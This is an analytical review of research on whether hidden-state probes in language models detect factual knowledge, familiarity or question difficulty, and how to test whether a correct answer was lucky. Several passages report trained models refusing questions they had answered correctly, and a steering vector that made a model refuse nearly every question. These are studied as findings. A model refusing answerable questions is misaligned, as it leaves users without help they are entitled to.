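A weak outside model can underestimate how much the question alone reveals about whether another model will answer correctly. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) used much stronger models, training Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. When the models were given Llama's answers, Qwen predicted which were correct more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers. When they were given only the questions, the two were about equally accurate at predicting Llama's success (77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen).

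If Llama had useful private information about its own knowledge, it should have predicted its own correctness better than the other model did. The two tied, but this is weak evidence that Llama lacks such information. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would have done about as well as either model. The experiment also differs from probing, because the researchers retrained the predictors and gave them a new prompt about whether a named model would answer correctly. Llama's hidden state while it answers a question could contain information that this procedure misses.

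Their results with a shared predictor are more persuasive. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on records of how eight models had answered, and compared it with eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's record. The shared predictor's AUROC was 0.041 higher on average. It predicted Qwen3 8B's own success with an AUROC of 0.867, while a copy trained only on Qwen3 8B's record reached 0.835. It also did better on Phi-3-mini than a predictor trained on that model's record (0.876 against 0.853), although its own training data did not include Phi-3-mini.

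These predictors saw the answers, so they could succeed by recognizing either correct answers or easy questions. But sharing also raised accuracy by about two percentage points when the predictors saw only the question. Evidently, much of what predicts one model's success also predicts other models' success.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues offer the main reply to this view. They argue that comparing a model's own probe with one trained on another model can miss information about the model itself, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If Gemma's hidden states show that Gemma has retrieved a fact, they also help predict whether Llama will get the question right. A probe on Gemma could then predict Llama's correctness as well as Llama's own probe does, even if both probes detect knowledge.

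The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three factual datasets (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained several probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the model's own hidden states at the end of the question, others used those of the other two models, and another used an 8-billion-parameter model designed to summarize text.

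On the full test sets, other models' states predicted a model's correctness about as well as its own states did in mathematics and, for two of the three models, on factual questions. Gemma's own states predicted its correctness on factual questions better than other models' states did, but Gemma's states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' correctness. This suggests that Gemma's advantage comes from representing questions better.

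The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes again on only the remaining questions, where one model was right and the other wrong. General difficulty cannot explain why only one model succeeded, because both faced the same question. One model may be better at sports and the other at history, but a probe trained on the second model's states to predict the first model's success can learn this pattern from the topic. If a probe trained on the first model's own states still predicts its success better, those states probably contain information that the second model's states lack.

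On factual questions, a model's own states predicted correctness better than other models' states in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in mathematics they had no advantage. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers, appeared at around layers 10 to 15 and grew from there, which would make sense if it comes from retrieving facts from memory. In mathematics, no layer had a consistent advantage, and on GSM1K other models' states usually predicted better.

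The factual advantage is small. The reported figure of about 5% is a share of the gap between the best outsider's AUROC and a perfect score. When a 32-billion-parameter model was added to the outsiders, the advantage averaged over layers was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for the three original models. These figures imply that a probe on a model's own states had an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.57 on the questions where models disagreed, compared with about 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions. Even at the best layer, it was below 0.6. A probe that detected knowledge well should have done much better, because a model's success on these questions depends most on what it has that the other model lacks.

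The test also puts outsiders at a disadvantage. An outsider that perfectly detected whether Gemma succeeds, and used this to predict Llama's success, would be right on 80% of factual questions overall but wrong on every question where the models disagree. Part of the gap between the probes may therefore come from misleading information in the outsider's states rather than useful information in the model's own.

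This weakens one of the researchers' arguments. They considered whether disputed questions might simply be harder, and replied that greater difficulty should hurt all probes equally, whereas performance fell more for outsiders, the probes that read a different model's hidden states. But outsiders should lose more anyway if their own model's success misleads them. The basic conclusion still holds, because outsiders can be misled this way only if the hidden states they read contain information specific to that model, but the size of the gap is not a good measure of how much model-side information a model has.

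Ashuach and colleagues also measured how much of the signal came from a question's subject alone. They replaced each question with a sentence that began "This text discusses" and listed only the question's names and nouns, then trained probes on the model's hidden states for that sentence. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. The sentence did not say what the question was, so the model could not have retrieved the answer in the usual way. Much of a probe's success on factual questions therefore seems to come from how familiar the subject is.

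### Model-specific luck

An advantage on disputed questions shows that hidden states contain something specific to the model, but that could be a lucky association instead of knowledge. Suppose Llama's training text made it associate a certain surname with Sweden, and Gemma's made it associate the same surname with Norway. If both are asked for the birthplace of an obscure Swede with that surname, Llama is right and Gemma is wrong. A probe on Llama's hidden states could detect the strength of its association and correctly predict that Llama will be right, even though Llama would have given the same answer if the person had been born in Norway.

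Disputed questions should also contain an unusually high share of lucky answers. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both know the answers to 500, each knows another 100 that the other does not, and neither knows the remaining 300. When a model does not know the answer, it guesses right 20% of the time, independently of the other model.

The first model answers 680 questions correctly, 600 from knowledge and 80 by luck, so luck accounts for 12% of its correct answers. The share is higher among the 128 questions that the first model gets right and the second guesses wrong. The first model knows the answers to 80 of these and guesses the other 48, so luck accounts for 38%. In this invented example, the models agree on 74% of questions, which is close to the real rates.

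Selecting questions on which two models disagree therefore removes many facts that both know and keeps many guesses that only one gets right. This is a good way to find information about the model rather than the question, but it poorly identifies what the model knows. A researcher could improve it by changing the disputed questions and checking which ones the model still answers correctly.

### How much depends on the model and the outsider

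Probes may also detect more in some models than in others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes on small models with predictors that use only the question's text. One set of 784 questions included well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the training data ended. Qwen3 1.7B answered 62%, 33% and 20% of the questions in these groups correctly. A probe on its hidden states was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best text predictor, which was given each question's group. Among the obscure questions alone, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the best text predictor. Both differences were within the noise.

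The result was very different for Llama 3.2 3B, whose probe was about 25 points more accurate than the text predictors on PopQA and about 21 points more accurate on TriviaQA, both standard trivia datasets. On PopQA, the probe's advantage was only 4.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 5.8 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Published reports on the Qwen model describe no such training. The refusal training could have made Llama represent the limits of its knowledge more clearly, although Kazei did not test this by training a model with and without it.

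Llama's probe beat the outside predictors by over 20 points here, while the probe on a larger Llama model had no advantage on the full test sets of Ashuach and colleagues. Differences between the outside predictors probably explain much of this. Kazei's text predictors used word counts and features such as length and topic, which contained little information about how well known a person was. Another language model's hidden states contain much more. Kazei's comparison between Qwen and Llama is still informative because it used the same kind of outside predictor for both models, but not all of the 25 points reflect knowledge specific to Llama.

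### What hidden states add to the visible answer

Once a model has started to answer, a predictor can also use the visible text and word probabilities. A probe is useful in practice only if it improves on predictions made from these. Li and colleagues found that hidden states added little to a predictor based on outputs. They combined five sources of information: the chosen answer, its format, its full text, the prompt, and signals from generation, such as word probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. They trained a separate predictor on each source and another to combine the scores.

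In one of their tasks, a model was given a description of a cybersecurity weakness or attack technique and had to supply its identifier. For Qwen2.5 7B, the hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.944, but the combined predictor reached 0.989 without them, and adding them raised this by only 0.0016. The hidden states added little because an answer counted as an error only if it contained an identifier that did not exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness could count as correct. A predictor could therefore do well by learning which identifiers exist, and the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

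Hidden states added more on multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 0.060 when the combined predictor was given only the text of the chosen option, and 0.039 when it was also given the model's full response. The apparent value of hidden states therefore depends on how well the researcher uses the visible information.

A probe that predicts correctness only slightly better than the model's outputs do may still detect knowledge rather than difficulty, because word probabilities and repeated samples can also reflect the model's knowledge. If a model gives "Sweden" a high probability because it has stored Lindgren's birthplace, a probe that detects the stored fact may predict correctness no better than that probability does.

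*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports another impressive result that shrank against better baselines. A 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token had to decide whether statements in logic puzzles were true, false or unknown. A probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in cases where it had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's word probabilities.

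On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the comparison included six facts about each puzzle, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof. With these facts, the baseline reached 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the improvement may have been due to chance. One of the six facts was the correct option, which a predictor would not have in practice.

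Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a simple classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75%. In most pairs, the wrong attempt went on to state its answer sooner than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the others. It seems to have detected mainly that the model was about to answer early, which on these puzzles often meant answering wrongly. On school mathematics problems, it chose correctly in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

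### Do reasoning models know when they are right?

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim about models that write out long chains of reasoning. Such a model often reaches an answer, writes something like "wait" or "alternatively", and tries another approach. The researchers split the reasoning at these words, used another language model to grade each intermediate answer, and trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each part.

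The AUROC was generally above 0.7, and for one 32-billion-parameter model it exceeded 0.9 on problems from a difficult mathematics competition. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe could predict whether the next intermediate answer would be right before the model wrote it. Halfway through a part, the probe's accuracy was 10 points below its peak of 79%. When the researchers stopped the model as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a high probability of being correct, the model wrote up to 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. The researchers conclude that these models encode whether their answers are correct but do not use this information efficiently.

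A probe that detected only difficulty could produce some of the same results. Early answers to easy problems are usually right, so stopping early on those problems would save tokens with little loss of accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on school mathematics also scored 0.80 on the harder problems in MATH, close to the 0.84 of a probe trained on those problems, but only 0.56 on logic questions. If the probe detected a general sense of being right, it should have worked on logic too. Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence that hidden states predict correctness than that models know when they are right.

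In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a baseline that uses only the text. They trained the probes on the reasoning of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. The probes predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. The baseline, a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probes' advantage was real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that a probe uses information in the hidden states.

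They also asked whether probes could find the step at which a solution went wrong. They had the model write several new continuations from points along each failed solution and counted how many reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first after which the success rate never rose above 10%. These steps tended to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model, so always picking a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length was a reasonable guess. A probe trained to find the failing step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat it under one of two training methods, so the hidden states seem to contain a little information about the failing step beyond the solution's length.

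The same continuations distinguish three kinds of failure. Some problems were out of the model's reach from the start. In other cases, one step ruined a promising solution. In the rest, which Subhnil and colleagues call near misses, the model could still have reached the right answer at every point they checked. For the larger model, the correctness probe gave at least an even chance of success to 81% of the ruined solutions and to about the same share of attempts at problems out of reach, but to only 47% of near misses. These results also count against the idea that probes detect difficulty, because a probe that did so should give the lowest chances to the problems out of reach.

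## The view that correctness probes read strength of recall

A model can store a lot about a person and still answer a question about them wrongly. If many of its training texts mention Barack Obama and Chicago together, it may give Chicago as his birthplace, although he was born in Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues argue that correctness probes detect how strongly a model is drawing on such associations. If so, the probes should often miss errors of this kind.

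Strength of recall depends on what a particular model has stored, so this view can also explain the small advantage that a model's own hidden states have on questions where models disagree.

### How a model recalls a fact

The argument builds on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), a study of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Each layer of these models has two parts. Attention copies information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network processes each token's hidden state separately. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model typically reaches "Apple" in three steps:

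1. In the early layers, the feed-forward networks add information about Beats Music to the hidden state of the subject's last token.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at the last token uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state.

Geva and colleagues found these steps by blocking attention. They stopped the last token from receiving information directly from chosen earlier tokens, over nine neighboring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measured how the probability of the answer changed. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

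The subject's hidden state contains much more than the answer. When the researchers converted it into tokens with the model's final step, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If the third step extracted "Bangkok", the model would produce a false answer by the same process that usually produces true ones.

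Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. Saynova and colleagues later checked what appear to be the same GPT-2 XL answers for shortcuts, so some of the answers this account of recall is based on may have been guesses.

### Sorting false answers by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata, a public database. They left out relations such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from a name. They sorted the false answers by blocking attention from the last token to the person's name and measuring how much the model's output changed.

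Let P be the model's probabilities for the next token before blocking, Q the probabilities afterwards, and M the average of the two. The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no possible tokens in common. Suppose a model chooses between two names. If blocking changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.53. If it changes them only to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.01.

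A false answer with a large shift is an associated hallucination, because it depends on what the model has linked to the subject. One with a small shift is an unassociated hallucination, which the model would have produced for almost any subject. The researchers set the cutoff using the shifts they measured for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral's counts were similar.

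Associated errors are defined as errors that depend on the subject, so the finding that blocking the subject affects them as it affects correct answers means little. The hidden states are more informative. In Llama's early layers, the numbers in the subject's hidden state were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but smaller for unassociated errors. This suggests that the model had learned little about the people in the unassociated group.

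The difference persists at the last token of the prompt. The researchers compared hidden states within each group using cosine similarity, which is 1 for states that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to 0.5 among unassociated errors. When little information about the person reaches the last token, its hidden state mostly reflects the prompt's wording, which is the same for every person. Unassociated errors therefore form a cluster that a probe can easily detect, while associated errors are scattered among the correct answers.

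### Detecting the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers each time. They also tested two simple scores that need no access to hidden states. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

| Information used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
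| Last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The best probe on Mistral reached an AUROC of 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed gave about 0.62 and 0.84, so associated errors also tend to recur across samples. An AUROC of 0.69 means many mistakes. At a cutoff of 0.5, the probe on Llama's last token caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers.

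These results help explain how a probe can have a high AUROC without detecting truth. A hypothetical detector could give 1 to every answer that depends on the subject and 0 to the rest. If all of Llama's correct answers depended on the subject, each would outscore all 7,381 unassociated errors and tie with the 1,406 associated ones. The detector's AUROC would be (7,381 + ½ × 1,406) / 8,787, or 0.92, even though 29% of the answers it scored as 1 would be false.

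### Popular people and trained refusals

A subject's popularity affects which kind of error a model makes. Cheang and colleagues grouped people by monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough guide to how often they appear in training text. For the least popular group, Llama answered 5% of questions correctly, made associated errors on 1%, and made unassociated errors on 94%. For the most popular group, those figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Users are therefore right, on average, to trust a model more on famous subjects, but they will also see more associated errors, which probes miss.

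The researchers then trained the models to refuse questions they would get wrong. They paired 1,000 such questions with refusals and kept the original answers to 1,000 questions that the model got right. Llama trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly, almost the same rate as for associated errors. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that led to unassociated errors.

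Cheang and colleagues explain the difference by the geometry of the hidden states, where only unassociated errors share a pattern that a model can learn to refuse. This explanation fits the probe results, but the training was brief, with 2,000 examples and a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. More training might have taught the model to refuse more of the associated errors, at least for the people in the training data.

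### One association, true and false answers

Cheang and colleagues illustrate associated hallucinations with the link between Obama and Chicago. They suggest that a model may learn this link from sentences such as "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" and then give Chicago as his birthplace. The example sentence is itself false, because Obama taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mistake suggests that a strong association can lead people to state the wrong relation too.

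Suppose a model answers any question about Obama and a city with the city it most strongly associates with him. It correctly answers "Chicago" when asked where he taught law, but it gives the same answer when asked where he was born or where he studied, which is wrong. The correct answer is lucky, because the model would have given it even if he had taught in Boston. It also fails a test of safety that counts the other two questions as close cases. But it is still labelled "correct", and a probe that detects strength of recall would score it as highly as a fact the model knew.

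Another model might give the same true answer because it has stored where Obama taught and uses the word "taught" to find it. Blocking attention to "Barack Obama" would change the output of both models, so this test cannot distinguish the lucky answer from the known one. Only the known answer depends on the relation, which the second of the three steps supplies. A researcher could test for this dependence by changing the relation while still asking for a city.

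A model could get lucky in the same way on the relations in the experiment. If it answers every question about an actor's family with the relative it most often saw mentioned alongside the actor, it will be right whenever the question is about that relative. It could also come close on the prompt for the name of Joe Biden's father by repeating the son's name, since the father was called Joseph Biden too.

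The example of Biden's father also shows that an answer can depend on the subject without being recalled. If a model guesses "Sweden" because a name sounds Swedish, blocking attention to the name would change the answer. The method would therefore classify a false guess of this kind as associated, although the model had stored nothing about the person. The results on popularity suggest that such guesses were not the main source of associated errors here, since a name can contain clues whether or not the person is famous.

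### What the experiment leaves open

Cheang and colleagues sorted only the false answers by their dependence on the subject. They treated every correct answer as a fact the model had stored and recalled, so the experiment cannot show how many correct answers were lucky or how a probe scores the lucky ones. If the view is right, lucky answers should receive high scores, but nobody can check this with these labels.

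Taking the cutoff from correct answers also affects the comparison, because the errors counted as "associated" are the ones most like correct answers in one respect, and are therefore more likely to be like them in others. If some correct answers were guesses with little connection to the subject, they would also have lowered the cutoff.

The study used two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and asked only for short completions about people. Other models may store facts differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward networks are important for recall in GPT-style models, but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. Signs of recall that appear in Llama's early feed-forward layers might be weaker in Qwen-based models, or appear elsewhere.

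### Replies from those who think probes detect correctness

On associated errors, the best Llama probe reached 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), while the answer's probability and the subject's popularity did no better than chance. The hidden state evidently contains something that helps to separate true from false answers and that these two measures of familiarity don't capture. The conclusion that hidden states contain no information about truth is therefore too strong.

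The probe may be detecting something other than a representation of truth. Associated errors might on average involve slightly weaker recall than correct answers, since the method only requires them to pass a cutoff. They might also be more common for some relations than others, so a probe could improve its accuracy by distinguishing questions about spouses from questions about birth dates. Comparing true and false answers with the same relation and the same degree of dependence on the subject would test both explanations.

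Defenders can find better support in *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), which studies errors models make despite apparently knowing the answer. The researchers asked each trivia question six times and counted the fact as known if all six answers were right. Changing the instructions or the example before the question then led to errors on about 4% to 14% of known facts, depending on the model and the prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

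Simhi and colleagues tested whether these errors differed from those caused by ignorance by shifting the hidden states in the direction that separates correct answers from errors. On one trivia dataset, the shift corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts but only 5% to 7% of errors on facts the model had never answered correctly. The gap was consistent, though most errors of both kinds remained.

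Models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of their errors on known facts, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Methods that rely on the model's certainty or on special prompts did much worse on these errors than on errors in general. Linear probes did only slightly worse on them, and improved when their training data included a larger share of them. If probes detected only certainty, they should have done as badly on these errors as the certainty methods did.

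This is good evidence against equating a probe's score with confidence, but strength of recall could still explain the result. An unusual prompt might disturb recall, so that the model retrieves less about Greenland than usual, and a probe could detect this. These errors also differ from the ones Cheang and colleagues studied, because the model had given the right answer six times under another prompt. A model that has only ever associated Obama with Chicago would have no right answer to recall. Six correct answers also do not rule out luck. Someone who knew only that Greenland is in the Arctic could guess the polar bear every time, and the Arctic fox would also be a reasonable guess.

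*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) finds a similar gap between having facts and using them. In each question, a model had to choose between two scientists. Separate questions tested whether it knew the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist and the fact that fitted the right one. In one setting of Anthropic's model Claude, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist. Being able to recall each fact separately was evidently not enough to make the model combine them.

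Two other papers partly support the defenders. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compares measures of a model's uncertainty and finds that internal signals are best at detecting confabulations, which are false answers that express no doubt. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) finds that hidden states reveal when a model is reasoning from a corrupted earlier step, even though its stated confidence does not. But detecting a corrupted step is different from detecting that a remembered fact is false, because the evidence of corruption may be in the text the model has just processed.

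### Errors that a model repeats

Associated errors tend to recur, but an error can also recur without strong recall. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) separates false answers that a model repeats from those that vary between samples. In one repeated error, the model answers that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. The model may have stored nothing about Noto and guessed baseball because his name is Japanese and the sport is popular in Japan.

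The researchers sampled three answers to each question from each of four models. Disagreement among the samples detected errors that varied across samples with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but errors that repeated with only 0.34 to 0.55. They point out that this comparison is nearly circular, because they used agreement both to define the groups and to detect the errors. When they kept the groups but measured how much the wording or meaning of the full responses varied, the gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. These measures still compare several responses, so some circularity may remain.

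Darshan and colleagues ran a stricter test on two diffusion language models, which fill in a whole answer over many steps instead of writing it token by token. They trained detectors on how a single answer took shape, with no information about the other samples. Repeated errors were harder to detect than varying ones, but the detectors still identified them with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79, so a single answer can give some sign of them.

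The share of errors that were repeated ranged from 16% to 77% and depended heavily on the model. Of 347 questions that both diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, got wrong, 181 produced a repeated error in LLaDA and varying errors in Dream, while only 17 showed the reverse. A detector could look much better when tested on a model like Dream than on LLaDA, just because Dream makes fewer repeated errors, which are hard to catch.

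### Familiar names and false details

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looks for familiarity directly. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction ideally stands for one recognizable feature. The researchers counted a film, song, city or basketball player as known if a Gemma 2 model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

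They found directions that were active almost only for known or only for unknown names. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan", and the same pair distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*. The researchers also tested whether the model uses these features, by adding a multiple of a direction d to the hidden state:

h_new = h + αd

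Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller chat model refuse nearly every question, and could make it refuse questions about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction could make it invent facts about a nonexistent player. The "unknown" direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which interferes with the third step of recall. A familiarity signal therefore helps determine whether the model tries to recall anything.

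Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model might guess some attributes of something it does not know, so their "known" group may include lucky guesses. They also found a separate feature that is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. This feature predicted errors on questions the model answered, with an AUROC of 0.73. Familiarity may therefore be only one of several signals a correctness probe can use.

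*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measures how much a model's familiarity with a name can differ from the correctness of its answers. Brzezinka tested four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Linear probes separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. But when the models gave five one-sentence answers about each of 42 famous athletes, a strict grader found the smallest model fully correct for none of the athletes and the largest for 19. A more lenient grader, which accepted omissions and cut-off sentences, raised these figures to 6 and 33.

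The models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Within the famous group, probes separated correct from false answers much less consistently. The largest model had the best result, 0.93, but Brzezinka considers it only suggestive because results varied between models and grading rules, and one probe did worse than the best probes trained on shuffled labels. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about invented people, the models refused twice and hedged once.

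## Testing whether a right answer could easily have been wrong

To judge whether a belief is safe, philosophers have to imagine nearby cases in which the believer might have gone wrong. A researcher can create such cases for a language model by changing the prompt, then count the errors. This perturbation test gives each right answer a safety score, and the researcher can check whether a correctness probe rates safe answers above unsafe ones.

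### Safety as a share of nearby cases

The neighborhood of an answer is the set of changed cases that a test counts as close to the original. The safety of the answer is

S = (cases in the neighborhood that the model answers correctly) / (cases in the neighborhood that it answers at all)

The method of answering has to stay the same throughout the test. The formula leaves out refusals because only a false belief in a close case makes a belief unsafe, and a model that declines to answer has not formed a false belief. A cautious model that gives 12 right answers, 3 wrong ones and 15 refusals therefore scores 0.8, but it would score 0.4 if refusals counted as failures.

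Suppose a model is asked where two invented people were born, and it correctly answers Sweden for Karin Sjöberg, an obscure painter, and Argentina for Luc Moreau, an obscure composer. A researcher asks each question in 30 other wordings, such as "What is Luc Moreau's country of birth?" The model answers "Sweden" for Sjöberg in 28 of them. For Moreau, it answers "Argentina" in 13 and "France" in 17. The safety scores are 28/30 (0.93) for Sjöberg and 13/30 (0.43) for Moreau, even though both answers to the original wording would be labeled correct.

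If the 30 wordings were a random sample of the ordinary ways to ask, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0.79 to 0.98 for Sjöberg and 0.27 to 0.61 for Moreau. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the model might still be right about Moreau in slightly more than half of all wordings.

### Choosing the neighborhood

The scores can change a great deal with the neighborhood. Here are invented results for the same two answers, with 30 cases in each row:

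| Neighborhood | Right about Sjöberg | Right about Moreau |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, sampled again | 30 | 29 |
| Other wordings | 28 | 13 |
| Same wording after a distracting passage | 25 | 9 |
| Birthplaces of people with similar names | 19 | 11 |
| Other open questions about the same person | 2 | 21 |

Sampling again tests only whether randomness in the model's word choice changes the answer. Without that randomness, every answer that was right at first would score 1. The rewordings test whether the answer depends on how the question is phrased, and the distracting passages test whether other material in the prompt can change it.

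The last row reverses the order. The model can answer many questions about Moreau but almost none about Sjöberg, so it probably guessed "Sweden" from her name. Rewording the question could not expose this guess because every version contained her name. Moreau's name suggests France, so a model guessing from it would rarely answer "Argentina". The model's 13 right answers about him suggest that it has stored the fact but often fails to retrieve it.

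The last row is evidence about how the model arrived at "Sweden". It does not strictly measure the safety of the answer about Sjöberg's birthplace, because a question about her teacher has a different answer, which the model may reach in a different way. Averaging all five rows would give 0.69 for Sjöberg and 0.55 for Moreau and hide the reversal. It is better to report each neighborhood separately and to choose the neighborhoods before seeing the results, because a researcher who can choose them afterwards can make almost any answer look safe or unsafe.

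### Varying the question in arithmetic

17 × 23 is always 391, so the nearby cases have to be other problems. Suppose a model gets the last digit from 7 × 3 = 21, estimates the product as 20 × 20 = 400, and picks the closest number below 400 that ends in 1. It answers 391 however the question is worded. But the same procedure gives 398 for 17 × 24, where the correct answer is 408, and 394 for 18 × 23, where the correct answer is 414. It also fails on 16 × 23 and 17 × 22, so the model's success on 17 × 23 is safe across rewordings but not across nearby problems.

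The changed problems should be about as hard as the original. If a model fails on 4,871 × 9,236, we learn little about whether it got 17 × 23 right by luck.

Rewording can cause errors in mathematics too. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school word problems fell from 94.0% with the original wording to 89.7% on average across wordings. But their rewordings preserved the numbers, so a model that had memorized a problem's answer could still answer it correctly.

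### Right in all 30 samples, then wrong

A common way to check an answer is to sample it repeatedly, but Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Illusions of Confidence?* that this can reveal little. They collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples. For each question, they then showed the model one plausible wrong answer, attributed to multiple other AI systems, and asked again. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

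This large drop doesn't show that two-thirds of the original answers were lucky. A model shown that several other systems agree may adopt their answer instead of relying on its memory, as a person who knew the answer might. If the method being tested is recall, an answer copied from others doesn't count against it.

The size of the drop also depended on the setup. In the main experiments with the same model, unanimous wrong answers reduced accuracy to 62% on one group of facts and 81% on another. Adding one system that gave the right answer raised accuracy markedly in both groups.

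Xu and colleagues also tried passages that contained only true statements about a rival answer, so the model had no reason to defer to them. In one example, the model had named Queen Emma in every sample as the co-founder of a hospital in Hawaii. When the prompt first mentioned that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, the model named Victoria. This comes closer to testing safety, because nobody had told the model that Victoria founded the hospital. But the question in that prompt also called the king "the fourth monarch of Hawaii" instead of naming him, so the new wording may have contributed to the error.

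In another example with the same problem, the model correctly said that a railroad in Maine began in Belfast, but the original question had stated that the line ran from Belfast to Burnham Junction. The stress-test version left this out. A test that changes both the wording and the context cannot show which change caused an error.

### Related questions as a sign of safety

Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which answers would survive such pressure. For each of 2,000 facts they wrote about eight related questions, such as whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. (The model said no, although it had just named her as a founder.) They combined the results into one score:

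score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

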